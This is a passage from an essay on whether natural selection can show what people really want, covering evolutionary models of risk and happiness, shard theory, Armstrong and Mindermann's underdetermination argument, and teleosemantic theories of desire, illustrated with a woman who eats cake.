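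| Type | Typical growth per generation | Typical growth over ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.4 | About 29-fold |
| Risky, shared luck | About 1.22 | About 7.6-fold |
| Risky, independent luck | 1.75 | About 269-fold |

The word "typical" matters when luck is shared, because a few very lucky histories pull up the average. Averaged over every possible history, the risky type still grows 269-fold in ten generations. One history in 1,024 has ten good generations in a row, which multiplies the type by 59,049. But the risky type has only about a 38% chance of being ahead of the safe type after ten generations, and about a 7% chance after a hundred.

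Robson worked out the general principle in 1996, and Robson and Samuelson restate it. Selection favours the highest expected number of offspring when luck is independent across individuals, but the highest expected logarithm of that number when luck is shared. The safe option has a logarithm of about 0.34, while the risky one has an expected logarithm of about 0.20, the average of ln 3 and ln 0.5. When luck is shared, selection therefore favours the safe option, even though the risky one has a higher mean number of offspring.

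Whether the theory predicts bold people or cautious ones therefore depends on how much of our ancestors' risk was shared. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, a blog post on Robson and Samuelson's work, Collins writes that human populations would have faced a lot of shared risk, including changes in climate, drought and crop failures. Drought is plausible for any period, but crops could fail only after farming began, about ten thousand years ago. Each hunter's luck in finding meat was probably much closer to independent. Nobody has records of how the fertility of ancestral groups varied from year to year, and if we inferred it from how people feel about risk today, we would be assuming what the theory is supposed to predict.

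A lineage facing shared luck can also outgrow either type by mixing the two. Suppose about 34% of its members gamble in each generation and the rest play safe. A good generation multiplies the lineage by 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 1.4 = 1.944, and a bad one by 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 1.4 = 1.094. Its typical growth is √(1.944 × 1.094), or about 1.46 per generation, which compounds to about 44-fold over ten generations, compared with 29-fold for the safe type. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) shows that a mixed population grows fastest when luck is shared. In this example, the boldest members would need a guaranteed 1.75 offspring to give up the gamble, while the most cautious would accept about 0.86.

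Heller and Nehama also find a simple rule that comes close to the best mixture. It spreads people's risk aversion evenly from 0 to 2 on a standard scale where 0 means indifference to risk. Under that rule, about 33% would gamble here, almost exactly the best share. The theory therefore predicts that people will differ in how they treat risk, so an observer can't use it to decide that a timid or reckless person is failing to act on what she wants.

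Whether selection favours aversion to shared risk depends on how we describe the risk. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, model populations that grow continuously. In those terms, the risky type has a growth rate of about 1.10 in good times and −0.69 in bad times, for an average of 0.20. A population growing steadily at 0.20 would end up the same size, so variation in the rate doesn't reduce growth. If we use growth factors instead, the same gamble has a mean of 1.75, and the population's long-run growth falls well short of that. Robson and Samuelson explain that these are two descriptions of one lottery. The safe type, with a rate of 0.34, grows faster under either description. The choice of description matters more for predictions about food or money, because we have to decide whether extra food changes the rate at which people have children or the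 number they have at one time. Robatto and Szentes also treat natural disasters, which kill part of the population at once, separately from changes in birth and death rates.

Robson and Samuelson show that shared risk matters again, even with continuous growth, once the model includes the years between birth and fertility. Their version predicts that people will seek shared income risks when young and avoid them as they age. They note that people might therefore move out of the stock market later in life, which they find empirically plausible. That is rather weak support, since older investors may simply need the money sooner.

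Besides attitudes to risk, Robson and Samuelson's (2011) survey, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, covers impatience and the desire for status. Cambridge University Press scheduled their book of the same title for about the end of September 2026, with chapters on how utility adapts to circumstances and a discussion of the difficulties this causes for welfare economics.

### Why satisfaction fades

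One difficulty arises in inferring what people want from what makes them happy. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a tool for ranking possible actions. In the model, selection favours happiness that depends on success relative to a reference point, which keeps moving to match what the individual can achieve. Habits and comparisons with other people are special cases of this moving reference point. Happiness therefore rises and falls but keeps returning to its long-term average.

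Suppose, as a simplification, that a woman's happiness equals her income minus the income she is used to, and that each year what she is used to moves halfway toward what she has. She is used to £40,000 and begins to earn £60,000. Counting in thousands, her happiness is 20 in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth. By then she is hardly happier than before the rise. But going back to £40,000 in the fourth year would put her at −17.5, so the small gain that remains doesn't show that she never wanted the money.

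On this model, a person's happiness is evidence of which of two options she favours at a given time. It is much weaker evidence of whether her life as a whole contains what she wants, or whether she has more of what she wants than her neighbour does. This makes it harder to apply the view that people prefer whatever satisfies them. If a survey found that a woman who eats cake is as content as her sister who doesn't, we would learn very little about whether either of them wanted cake.

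Inferring what people want from their choices has a different problem. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection may have produced this error. If people expected their satisfaction to adjust, they could make distorted choices between present and future. Separating the values that guide choice from the satisfaction that follows reduces this distortion. So if the cake eater expects more pleasure each evening than she gets, her choices and her experience give different estimates of how much she likes cake. Selection may explain why the estimates differ, but that explanation is no basis for choosing between them.

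Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue more broadly in *Biological welfare economics* that selection shaped all human emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that increase relative reproductive success. They criticise economists who measure well-being by how happy people say they are, and Rayo and Becker's model gives this criticism some support. However, people can care about a feeling for its own sake even if it evolved to steer behaviour. Pain presumably evolved for that reason, and most people sincerely want less of it.

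### How much the genome can specify

The economic models mostly assume that selection can adjust how much a creature likes a given thing. That is plausible for sweetness, since the genome can build taste receptors and connect them to the brain. It is harder to see how the genome could do the same for things that people have to learn about.

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that the genome can't hardcode a fear of death. Children have to learn what death is, and the concept probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. The genome therefore can't specify which brain activity counts as thinking about death, so it can't contain an instruction to produce fear whenever that activity occurs. Turner infers that there are many values and biases the genome can't hardcode.

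If he is right, selection could give the cake eater a liking for sweetness directly, but not a wish for low blood pressure, because she was born with receptors for sweetness and had to learn the concept of blood pressure. This difference doesn't make the liking more truly hers than the wish.

Samuelson and Swinkels had already described a similar limit. They observe that a fairly complete description of basic grammar could fit in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what people know about nutrition would take thousands. It is therefore unsurprising that people are born with tastes rather than knowledge of vitamins. In their model, selection can attach utility to an uneaten steak only if the steak reliably stimulates the senses, as a sizzling steak does but one in a grocer's freezer doesn't.

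*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences explain differences between people, to criticise "shard theory", which Turner developed with the computer scientist Quintin Pope. According to shard theory, people's values develop during their lives as fairly simple inborn reward circuits reinforce some of their thoughts and actions. If genetic differences partly explain why people hold different values, the genome must affect values somehow, but it could do so by the indirect route that Turner allows. For example, genes that made a child more sensitive to sweetness, or more anxious among strangers, would change what that child found rewarding and so what she came to value.

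A stronger reply is that human brains evolved from simpler ones, which already had circuits for hunger, danger and mating long before any animal had concepts of them. Later brains could have kept these circuits, and signals from the body could have connected them to whatever the animal learned. The genome would then not need to encode where the brain stores the concept of food, because a hungry child would connect that concept to the old signals through her own experience. This explains wanting food better than it explains fearing death, since nobody has experienced death, though a child who has felt breathless or nearly fallen has felt something she can connect to it.

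A commenter on *The heritability of human values* who also doubted Turner's wording compared about 25,000 human genes with roughly 100 trillion connections in the brain. The commenter guessed that describing the inborn reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. Counting genes is a crude way to measure what a genome can build, but most of the detail in an adult's likes almost certainly comes from experience. Part of the remaining dispute is about wording, because one person may call a gene's influence on learning "indirect" where another would say that the gene specifies the value.

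Pope then asks which comparisons best predict the values that training will produce in AI systems. He gives about 60% of the weight to how individual people learn their values and about 4% to how evolution shaped the species. Several of his reasons also apply to humans. The human species evolved only once, in conditions that nobody can now observe in detail. Billions of people are learning their values today, and researchers can watch them and run experiments.

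He also argues that a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings "screen off" her evolutionary history, meaning that once we know all three, we can learn nothing more about her values from her ancestry. This is right, but nobody knows anyone's reward circuits in full, so evolution is still evidence about them. A researcher who had never heard of ancestral scarcity, for example, might be slower to look for an inborn liking for sugar.

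Pope explained that his 4% referred only to the weight of evidence for predicting AI, but his weights are also easy to misread as shares of causation. By that reading, a snake with human intelligence raised in human society should share 96% of human values. When a reader asked about such a snake, Pope agreed that it would probably value very different things because its reward circuits would differ.

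Another explanation of why people don't pursue fitness itself is that ancestral humans had no concept of it. None of them could value it more than others did, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. People do care about children, lineage and legacy, which are fairly close to fitness. Now that the concept exists, some people could come to value it and pass that tendency on, so Robin Hanson's prediction that our descendants will want descendants directly could still come true.

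Pope would advise looking at the cake eater's own past before that of her species. Perhaps her grandmother baked every Sunday, and cake still makes her feel looked after. That would explain why she craves cake when ripe fruit is just as sweet. But a psychologist who knew all this would still have to decide whether she wants the cake or has a habit left over from childhood.

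## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Theories of selection predict roughly what people will like. Anyone who also wants to use evolution to decide which of the cake eater's impulses count as wants has to answer the following argument.

1. Natural selection acts on what organisms do.
2. Compatible pairs do the same things in every situation.
3. So the fact that an agent evolved does not favour one compatible pair over another.
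4. To favour one, we need a premise about what evolved agents tend to want.
5. The evidence for that premise comes from evolved agents whose wants somebody has already assigned.

If all five steps hold, we can't use evolution to learn which behaviours show wants and which show mistakes.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the theorem behind step 2 and conclude that observers need normative assumptions. Step 4 applies that conclusion to evolution, which they mention only in passing. Steps 1, 3 and 5 and the calculation of odds below go beyond their paper.

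Two imaginary women, Ann and Beth, show how the first three steps fit together. Both resolve each morning to give up cake, and both eat it every evening. Ann wants to be healthy but gives in, while Beth wants the cake and makes resolutions because she enjoys making them. They behave identically in every situation, so they eat the same food, attract the same partners and raise the same number of children. Selection among their ancestors therefore could not have favoured people like Ann over people like Beth.

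### Why the odds stay the same

The same reasoning has a short Bayesian form. Let E stand for everything we know about human evolution, and let (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂) be two pairs compatible with the policy π. Bayes' rule gives their odds once we take E into account:

P(p₁, R₁ | E) / P(p₂, R₂ | E) = [P(E | p₁, R₁) / P(E | p₂, R₂)] × [P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂)]

Suppose E depends on a pair only through the behaviour it produces, so that P(E | p, R) = P(E | p(R)). Both pairs produce π, so the top and bottom of the first fraction on the right are both P(E | π), and the fraction equals 1. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds.

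Evolution may still have some bearing on wants. Suppose the only behavior in question is whether a woman eats cake in the evening. Before learning anything about her, an observer assigns an 80% chance that she mainly wants health and a 20% chance that she mainly wants cake. Independently of what she wants, the observer assigns a 50% chance that she is biased toward the present. She leaves the cake only if she wants health and has no bias. The observer learns about ancestral scarcity, and judges this evidence four times as likely if people like her eat the cake as if they leave it. The observer then sees her eat the cake.

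| Account | What she does | At first | After learning about evolution | After also watching her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants health, biased | Eats | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| Wants health, unbiased | Leaves it | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| Wants cake, unbiased | Eats | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Wants cake, biased | Eats | 10% | 14% | 17% |

The first account is four times as likely as the third in every column, as the equation requires. But the chance that she wants health falls from 80% to 71% when the observer learns about evolution, because that evidence counts against the only account in which she leaves the cake. Once the observer has watched her, learning about evolution doesn't change the probabilities, because the remaining accounts all predict the same behaviour.

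Even the fall to 71% depends on what the observer assumed about her planner. The chance that a woman who wants health will eat the cake is, in this example, just the chance that she is biased. An observer who thought everyone was unbiased would watch her eat and become certain that she wanted cake. One who thought everyone was biased would learn nothing about her wants and stay at 80%. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general formula:

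P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

They point out that this quantity is undefined without P(p), the probabilities of the different planners. They treat this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Brains that are expensive to run

Step 1 is false as stated. Selection acts on everything that affects how many offspring an organism leaves, not only its behaviour. For example, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, takes a long time to grow and can develop abnormally.

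With Robson's hundred foods, a creature that stores a value for each food can make all the same choices as one that stores a separate response for each pair, but the second creature needs more tissue, so it has to eat more and will probably leave fewer offspring. It also has more to inherit or learn before it can feed itself. When a new food appears, the first creature needs one more value and the second needs a hundred more responses. This last difference is one of behaviour, because a policy covers situations that haven't come up yet, so creatures that respond differently to a new food never shared a policy. The differences in energy and growth are enough on their own to refute step 1.

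Mutation makes the objection stronger. Watching one woman can't show what she would do with different wants, but a lineage does acquire different wants over thousands of generations. If a mutation makes a creature like nuts more, and its planner pursues what the creature likes, the creature will search for nuts, remember where they grow and carry them home. If the planner didn't respond to what the creature likes, the mutation wouldn't change its behaviour. A lineage with planners that respond to wants could adapt much faster, so selection may well have favoured them.

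The equal-odds result fails if the evidence depends on brains as well as behaviour. For each possible brain b, we now need the chance of the evolutionary evidence given that brain, and the chance of that brain given the pair:

P(E | p, R) = Σ P(E | b) × P(b | p, R), summed over all brains b

Suppose our evidence about evolution is ten times as likely if human brains store values as it is if they store separate responses. If the sensible account of the cake eater implies a brain that stores values, and the indifferent account implies one that stores separate responses, then the evidence multiplies the odds of the sensible account over the indifferent one by ten.

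That shift depends on P(b | p, R), which links planners and rewards to brains. We can't get this link from facts about energy or growth, because those facts are about tissue. Someone could agree that the woman's brain stores a value for cake, count that value as part of her planner, and still maintain that she wants nothing. Most people would find this absurd, but they would be relying on a view about what wants are, since both sides agree about the tissue.

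A poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how much an observer can learn from a mechanism and what it leaves out. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, either because she wants the money or because she wants Bob and would like to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. Suppose we can read the program Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Alice seems to want the money in the first version and Bob in the second.

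According to the paper, this works only if the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the number in the second program is actually Alice's estimate of her chance of losing. Then she calls because she expects not to lose, and she wants the money after all. We might test the number and find that it goes down as Bob looks more confident. That would fit a chance of winning, but it would also fit a chance of losing if Alice believes that confident players are usually bluffing. Brains have no labels, so neuroscientists have to supply them.

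Step 1 is weaker if we assume that a want is a stored value that the rest of the brain works to satisfy. Together with evidence about brains, this modest assumption rules out the accounts on which the cake eater wants nothing or wants the opposite of what she pursues. Armstrong has suggested other assumptions of this kind, such as that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. Brain evidence might also distinguish between some of the more plausible explanations. If she eats the cake because an untouched slice makes her miserable, her brain should respond to the slice differently than it would if she ate it because her health seemed far away.

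Other disputes are about how to divide a single brain into wants and biases. Two psychologists who disagree about whether her brain's evening response to cake is a want are describing the same tissue, which uses energy, grows and mutates in the same way whatever they call it. If a mutation made immediate pleasures count for more, one psychologist would say that her descendants had new wants and the other that they had a worse bias. Selection would act on those descendants in the same way under either description.

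The argument therefore needs a weaker first step: selection acts on what organisms do and on the bodies and brains behind it. The second step must then be about different ways of dividing one brain into wants and a planner. With those changes the third step follows again, though it covers fewer accounts. It still covers the ones that matter for a sugar tax, since nobody in that debate thinks the buyers want nothing.

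### Where evidence about evolved wants comes from

People who infer wants from evolution do have the kind of premise that step 4 calls for. The online essay *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* notes that goals are absent from chemistry but common in psychology, and looks for their origin in biology. It describes organisms as evolving sensory systems, ways of keeping their bodies stable, and responses that "seek to achieve goals" conducive to fitness. The post *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* states confidently that human values have a well-understood source, and that psychologists can make theoretical predictions about them and test these with standard methods. The hoped-for result is a scientific theory of what humans value and why, ideally including a "theory of errors" about when people are wrong about what they value.

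A theory of errors would be just what an observer of the cake eater needs. Step 5 is about how anyone could test one.

Inferring the body's goal from how it regulates temperature requires assuming that the body is fairly good at reaching its goals. People sweat when they are hot and shiver when they are cold, so we say that the body's goal is to stay at about 37°C. The same behavior would also fit a body that aims to overheat or freeze and reliably fails. Nobody should take that second account seriously, but the reason for dismissing it is the same assumption that sweating and shivering were supposed to support.

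Standard psychological methods run into the same difficulty when the answer is less obvious. A psychologist can offer the woman choices, time her responses or ask her what she wants. Her answer, "I want to eat less sugar", is also behavior, so her policy already includes it. To treat it as a sincere and accurate report of a want, the psychologist has to assume something about how her wants produce her words. Most of us would grant that assumption for a question about tea or coffee. With the cake, her words and her eating point to different wants, and the psychologist has to decide which is better evidence.

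Step 5 also needs to cover economic models. Samuelson and Swinkels derive a taste for food from selection without asking any creature what it wants, but they fix the planner in advance by having the creature take the option with the highest score. If the creature instead took the option with the lowest score and counted survival as −1, selection would give it a distaste for food exactly as strong as the original taste, and it would eat on the same occasions. Economists have good reasons to prefer the original version, such as convenience, but selection doesn't favor either one. Step 5 should therefore say that the evidence comes either from creatures whose wants somebody has assigned or from models whose planner somebody has assigned.

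Introspection is a more serious challenge to step 5. People are evolved creatures, and they seem to know some of their own wants without observing their own behaviour. A person with a headache doesn't infer that she wants the pain to stop from seeing herself reach for the aspirin. If her awareness of that want is knowledge, then at least one evolved creature has wants that nobody had to assign from behaviour.

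Introspection helps most when people already have little doubt about what they want. When the cake eater looks inward at eight in the evening, she finds both a craving and a resolution, and she may not be able to tell which is what she really wants. People's reports about their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1983 work by Schuman and Ludwig in which even the order of the questions affected these reports. When introspection does give a clear answer, the answer doesn't rely on facts about evolution. Those facts might matter again if someone infers that other people want what she wants because their minds evolved together with hers.

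It is easy to make assumptions about what people want without noticing. Armstrong describes programmers who build a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on although they wouldn't really want to read the article. The programmers collect examples, train a network on them and adjust it until the results look decent. This feels like ordinary debugging, but the programmers have to decide what readers really want in order to choose the examples and judge the results. Armstrong doesn't object to this where people's judgements agree, though he expects such a detector to do badly in unfamiliar situations. A researcher who collects clear cases of evolved wants, and then revises a theory until it fits them, relies on prior judgements about what people want in much the same way.

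### Whether every theory has this problem

A scientist could object that this argument holds claims about wants to a higher standard than other scientific claims. The equal-odds result applies to any two theories that make the same predictions, in any subject, and scientists manage by starting with sensible priors.

Armstrong accepts the first part, granting in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that no evidence will ever change the odds between general relativity and his theory of invisible angels. As described earlier, he answers that the choice between those theories makes no difference to an engineer building a satellite, but the choice between accounts of what a person wants matters to anyone who has to act on it.

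The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. A comment under the post points out that someone who cared about angels might act differently depending on whether she believed in them, even if the theories with and without angels predicted the same observations. She would even pay to stop anyone from tampering with her priors. So in physics too, the choice between theories with identical predictions can affect how someone should act, if her values depend on the difference. The problem comes up often with wants and rarely with gravity because anyone trying to help another person cares about that person's wants, while few people have values that depend on the hidden workings of gravity.

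Theories of what people want also differ in their purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends taking an "intentional stance" toward people and some machines, which means treating them as having beliefs and desires because this makes them easier to predict. One commenter in the debate over Armstrong and Mindermann's paper points out that if we think of each team in a hockey match as wanting to score, we can easily predict what happens when they change ends. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", which an observer takes in order to find out what people want and then satisfy it. An account of someone's wants can be ideal for prediction and still be the wrong one to act on, since a shop that predicts the woman's purchases perfectly doesn't need to know whether she will be glad of them.

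The scientist is right, however, that sensible priors can help a great deal in choosing between theories that fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why the angel theory deserves a low prior. Angels could push particles around in countless ways, and only a tiny fraction of them match general relativity. Giving that version of the angel theory the same prior as general relativity would mean choosing the prior after seeing the data.

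The same objection applies to the indifferent planner. Suppose there are four policies, which combine resolving or not resolving with eating or not eating, and an observer gives equal weight to two families of accounts. In the first, the woman's planner is indifferent, and all four policies are equally likely. In the second, she has ordinary wants and a familiar bias, and there is a 50% chance that she will resolve and then eat. If she does, the second family becomes twice as likely as the first. With twenty yes-or-no situations, there are more than a million possible policies, and the indifferent family gives each a probability of less than one in a million, so the second family could become far more than twice as likely.

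This is consistent with the equal-odds result, because the odds between two particular accounts that both fit her behaviour never change. The families' totals change because the accounts that don't fit drop out, and the indifferent family loses more of them. But a third family, made by negating every planner and every reward function in the second, would do exactly as well as the second. So would a family in which the woman has ordinary wants and a different bias, provided it assigned the same probability to what she did. An observer who prefers one of these families must have preferred it before seeing her behaviour.

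Inferring what people want depends on priors, just as inference in physics does, so wants aren't being held to a higher standard. That is a good answer to someone who claims we can never know what anybody wants, but it doesn't help someone who hoped to get the priors from evolution.

### Wants and files

Another commenter objected that if we replace "values" with "files" in the proof that humans have no values, we get a proof that computers have no files, which is ridiculous. A physicist who could simulate every particle in a computer would be able to predict everything it did without mentioning files. In the commenter's view, values are still a useful approximate way of describing a person, just as files are for a computer.

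This is a good objection to the claim that wants don't exist, or that talk about them is meaningless. But the numbered argument is about what we need to assume to find the cake eater's wants, and it is compatible with those wants being real, just as it is with there being files on her laptop.

The commenter supplies such an assumption for each case. He or she defines files as what you see when you click on the file viewer, and values as whatever makes what a person actually did better than most of what she could have done. The commenter admits that both definitions are a little naive, since someone still has to say what counts as a click or a possible action.

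The definition of values rules out some accounts of what the woman wants. The negated account fails because it makes eating the cake among the worst things she could do. The account on which she wants nothing also fails, because no action is then better than any other. Two plausible accounts remain. If she wants cake, eating a slice is better than nearly anything else she could do at that moment. If she wants to be healthy, eating the slice is worse than leaving it, but still better than eating the whole cake, drinking a bottle of gin or walking into traffic. Whether it is better than "most" possible actions depends on which actions we count. If the only options are eating the cake and leaving it, the wish for health fails the test.

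It can also be unclear whether a computer file still exists. When someone deletes a photograph, it often disappears from the viewer while the data stays on the disk, so the owner will say the file is gone and a forensic investigator will say it isn't. They can settle this easily because engineers designed the system, documented what its commands do, and can tell them which sense of "file" is in use. Nobody designed the cake eater, and a history of which traits spread among her ancestors is a poor substitute for that documentation. We can learn from it how a taste for sugar once helped her ancestors survive, but not whether her taste for it is a want or a fault.

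### Assumptions that seem obvious

Some people reply that the missing assumption is obviously true and that it is pedantic to demand a proof. If a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, they say, we can tell that he is angry and wants to hurt someone.

Armstrong has described how such exchanges usually go. He says that you cannot deduce B without assuming A. The other person answers that A is obviously true, so B is true. Armstrong then says he will assume A anyway. He thinks the two of them now differ only in emphasis. He chooses to accept A because it agrees with his intuitions, while the other person believes A is true because it agrees with theirs.

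This seems right for the man throwing punches, since both of them will step back whatever the status of A. It is less convincing as a general way to set the disagreement aside, because the difference matters once somebody rejects A. People who regard A as a truth have more reason than people who regard it as a choice to expect everyone to come to agree on it, and they may regard those who don't as mistaken.

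People do reject the assumptions needed for the cake eater. To rule out the negated account, it is enough to assume that what people pursue is generally closer to what they want than to its opposite, which is about as obvious as such assumptions get. Choosing between the remaining accounts takes a further assumption, such as that an inbuilt urge shows what a person really wants, or that a want she would disown on reflection isn't really hers. Neither of these is obvious, and people who have tried to give up smoking have reason to reject the one about urges.

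Armstrong made a related point when a critic pressed him about simplicity. He said he wasn't especially worried about the degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would rule them all out. But other pairs nearly as bad would then take their place, and ruling those out would take more information. Anyone who added all of it would have defined the right pair by hand.

Calling an assumption obvious also doesn't show that it was inferred from evolution. If it is obvious that the man wants to hurt someone, it was obvious to people who had never heard of natural selection.

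### A circle, a regress or an assumption

"Circular" can describe several different faults, and the argument supports some of these charges better than others.

An argument is viciously circular if its conclusion is among its own supports, because it then gives doubters no reason to change their minds. This would happen if we concluded that the woman wants the cake because evolved creatures want what their inbuilt urges point at, and then counted her wanting the cake among the examples supporting that general claim. Careful researchers would support the claim only with other cases, such as thirsty people who want water.

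Leaving it out can lead to a regress. We know that thirsty people want water because they drink it when they can, and because people generally drink what they want. We know that generalisation from seeing what people drink in other situations, where we also had to decide whether the drinking showed a want. Each step is different from the earlier ones, but it still makes the assumption and relies on the same kind of judgement it was meant to support.

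The researcher can end the regress by stating an assumption. She might say that she will count drinking when thirsty as evidence of a want, that she can't derive this from observation or from natural selection, and that anyone who disagrees should discount her results. This isn't circular, and every science has to make some assumption of this kind. She might also hope that her judgements about thirst, pain, sleep and cake support one another well enough to make the assumption more than a stipulation, but whether they do is a separate question.

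The argument shows that any inference from evolution to wants needs at least one assumption about wants that facts about selection can't provide, and that anyone who tries to do without one will end up in a circle or a regress. It doesn't show that every such inference is viciously circular. It is therefore a strong objection to presenting evolution as a neutral way to settle the dispute over the sugar tax, but a much weaker one to someone who has openly said what she will count as a want.

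Once she has said it, facts about evolution can make a difference. Suppose she assumes that an unlearned liking counts as a want and that a liking acquired from advertising doesn't. Then it matters how much of the woman's craving comes from an innate taste for sweetness and how much she learned from years of eating cake. Research on ancestral diets and newborn babies would help answer that. A colleague who assumed that a person's wants are whatever she would endorse on reflection could accept every finding in that research and still reach the opposite conclusion about the cake.

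## Reading wants off biological function

A researcher who has to state an assumption openly could reasonably choose one that biologists would find natural, such as that a creature wants what selection shaped its motives to bring about. Biologists reason this way about organs. They say the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because the pumping kept animals alive and the noise made no difference. If the cake eater's craving has a function in the same sense, that function might show what the cake eater wants.

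This is of limited use as a bridge premise because people mean at least three different things by it, and those meanings lead to different answers about quite ordinary behaviour.

### Three versions of the premise

The boldest version of this inference is that evolved creatures want fitness itself. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* comes close to this when it gives evolved agents a "terminal goal" (one pursued for its own sake) of self-interest, understood as genetic fitness. The same essay calls these agents executors of adaptations. In Tooby and Cosmides's sense, that means they act on evolved traits rather than pursue fitness itself, which is hard to combine with the first description. The essay also points out that there are now over eight billion people, so human behaviour must still serve fitness fairly well. But behaviour could serve fitness even if nobody wanted it.

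A more modest version is that creatures want the proxy, such as sweetness. Another version is that they want the effect that explains why selection kept the motive. A taste for sweetness spread because it led people to sugar, so on this version someone with a sweet tooth wants sugar, or the energy in it.

Suppose a well-fed man drinks an artificially sweetened cola, a couple who want no children use contraception, and another couple adopt an unrelated baby. Whether they count as getting what they want depends on which version of the function-based account we use.

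| Case | If they want fitness | If they want the proxy | If they want the effect that kept the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened cola | He loses little, as he has calories to spare | Yes, it is sweet | No, it has no sugar |
| Contraception | No, they leave no descendants | Yes, they have sex | No, nobody conceives |
| Adoption | No, the baby carries other people's genes | Yes, they have a baby to care for | No, it does nothing for offspring of their own |

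The fitness and effect columns match for contraception only because this couple want no children. A couple who use contraception to space their births, so that more of their children survive, gain fitness even though sex doesn't lead to conception when they use it.

Most people would choose the proxy column, but their reasons for doing so depend on already knowing what the people in the examples want. The man probably bought that cola because it has no sugar, so the effect column lists almost the opposite of what he wanted, and few adoptive parents think of their child as a failed attempt at something else. Someone who began with the effect column could reply that the cola left the man's craving unsatisfied and he hasn't noticed.

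The proxy version also needs someone to decide what the proxy is. For the adoptive couple it could be a living child, or only the look and sound of one, which a good enough doll would supply. The couple would be appalled to receive the doll, but again we know this from what we already believe about parents.

### What a desire is for

Philosophers have developed a more careful form of the effect version, in which what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander have defended the best-known theories of this kind, called "teleosemantics". By their definition, a trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait exists now because selection favoured earlier versions for producing that effect.

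In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as an example. Monkeys look up when they hear the call for an eagle. Even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle. Following Millikan, Papineau holds that the meaning depends on how the listener responds, rather than on what usually causes the call. The same reasoning applies when one part of a brain sends the signal and another part acts on it.

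Papineau brings in selection because his definitions of true belief and satisfied desire rely on each other. Roughly, a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the desires it works with, and a result satisfies a desire if acting on true beliefs would bring it about. His earlier chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* compares using the two definitions alone to solving "a single equation with two unknowns". Armstrong and Mindermann's p(R) = π, from the discussion of planners and rewards, also has two unknowns, and observers can't solve it either without adding something.

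Papineau adds the history of selection and uses it to determine desires before beliefs. A desire is for the result that selection favoured it for producing. Beliefs can then be inferred from desires and actions. If someone who wants ice cream goes to the fridge, she believes there is ice cream in it, because that would have to be true for the trip to get her what she wants. If this works, we can use facts about selection to determine what people want, which the circularity argument says we can't.

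One obstacle is that any desire has a long series of selected effects, which Papineau calls a "concertina" in *Is Representation Rife?*. The desire for sex leads to sex, then to conception, then to children. Sex that never led to children gave nobody an advantage, so children seem to qualify as the desire's function just as much as sex does. If so, the couple using contraception would again count as failing to get what they want.

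Neander found a way to pick out one function from such a series, and Papineau borrows it. In her example, a mountain antelope has a trait that alters its haemoglobin. This increases its uptake of oxygen, which lets it live higher up, where it finds more food and so has more young. All of these effects are functions of the trait. But if an antelope takes up no extra oxygen, the fault may lie in its lungs rather than in the trait. Only a failure to alter the haemoglobin would show that the trait was malfunctioning, so altering the haemoglobin is its specific function.

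In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, Papineau applies the test to a desire for food. The desire makes someone move her arm, the spoon enters her mouth, food reaches her stomach, she digests it, she stays healthy and eventually she reproduces. The arm movement depends on her believing that there is food on the spoon. If she believed it was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would make her walk there. So the desire's own function must be a later result, one it should produce whatever she believes. Digestion comes too late, because a failure there could be due to the stomach, so the function is to get food into the stomach. By similar reasoning, a desire for sex has fulfilled its function once sex takes place, so the couple using contraception do get what they want.

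The account also allows selection to work against what someone wants. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* describes Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unscratched than win a battle. Perhaps, because those who fight share in the spoils, selection has given people like him a tendency to believe falsely that they won't be hurt. If Cuthbert fights, his belief has served a biological purpose, but he hasn't got what he wanted. A theory that equated wants with fitness couldn't account for this.

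This improves on the cruder versions, but Papineau doesn't get the result about sex from biology alone. He starts from the fact that people often want sex specifically, rather than conception or children, and then asks whether his theory can explain it. He chose the malfunction test partly because it gives the answer he already believed.

Papineau also needs evidence that humans pursue intermediate goals at all, rather than aiming at reproduction and sometimes failing. His 1998 paper cites his own beer drinking, which continues after he learns that it only hinders his reproductive success. The earlier chapter cites people who keep eating chocolate although they know it makes them fat. Most of us would agree that these people want beer and chocolate, but a creature that wanted only descendants and had poor self-control would also keep drinking. Papineau assumes that the drinking shows a desire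 rather than a failure of planning, and the cake eater's case depends on that assumption.

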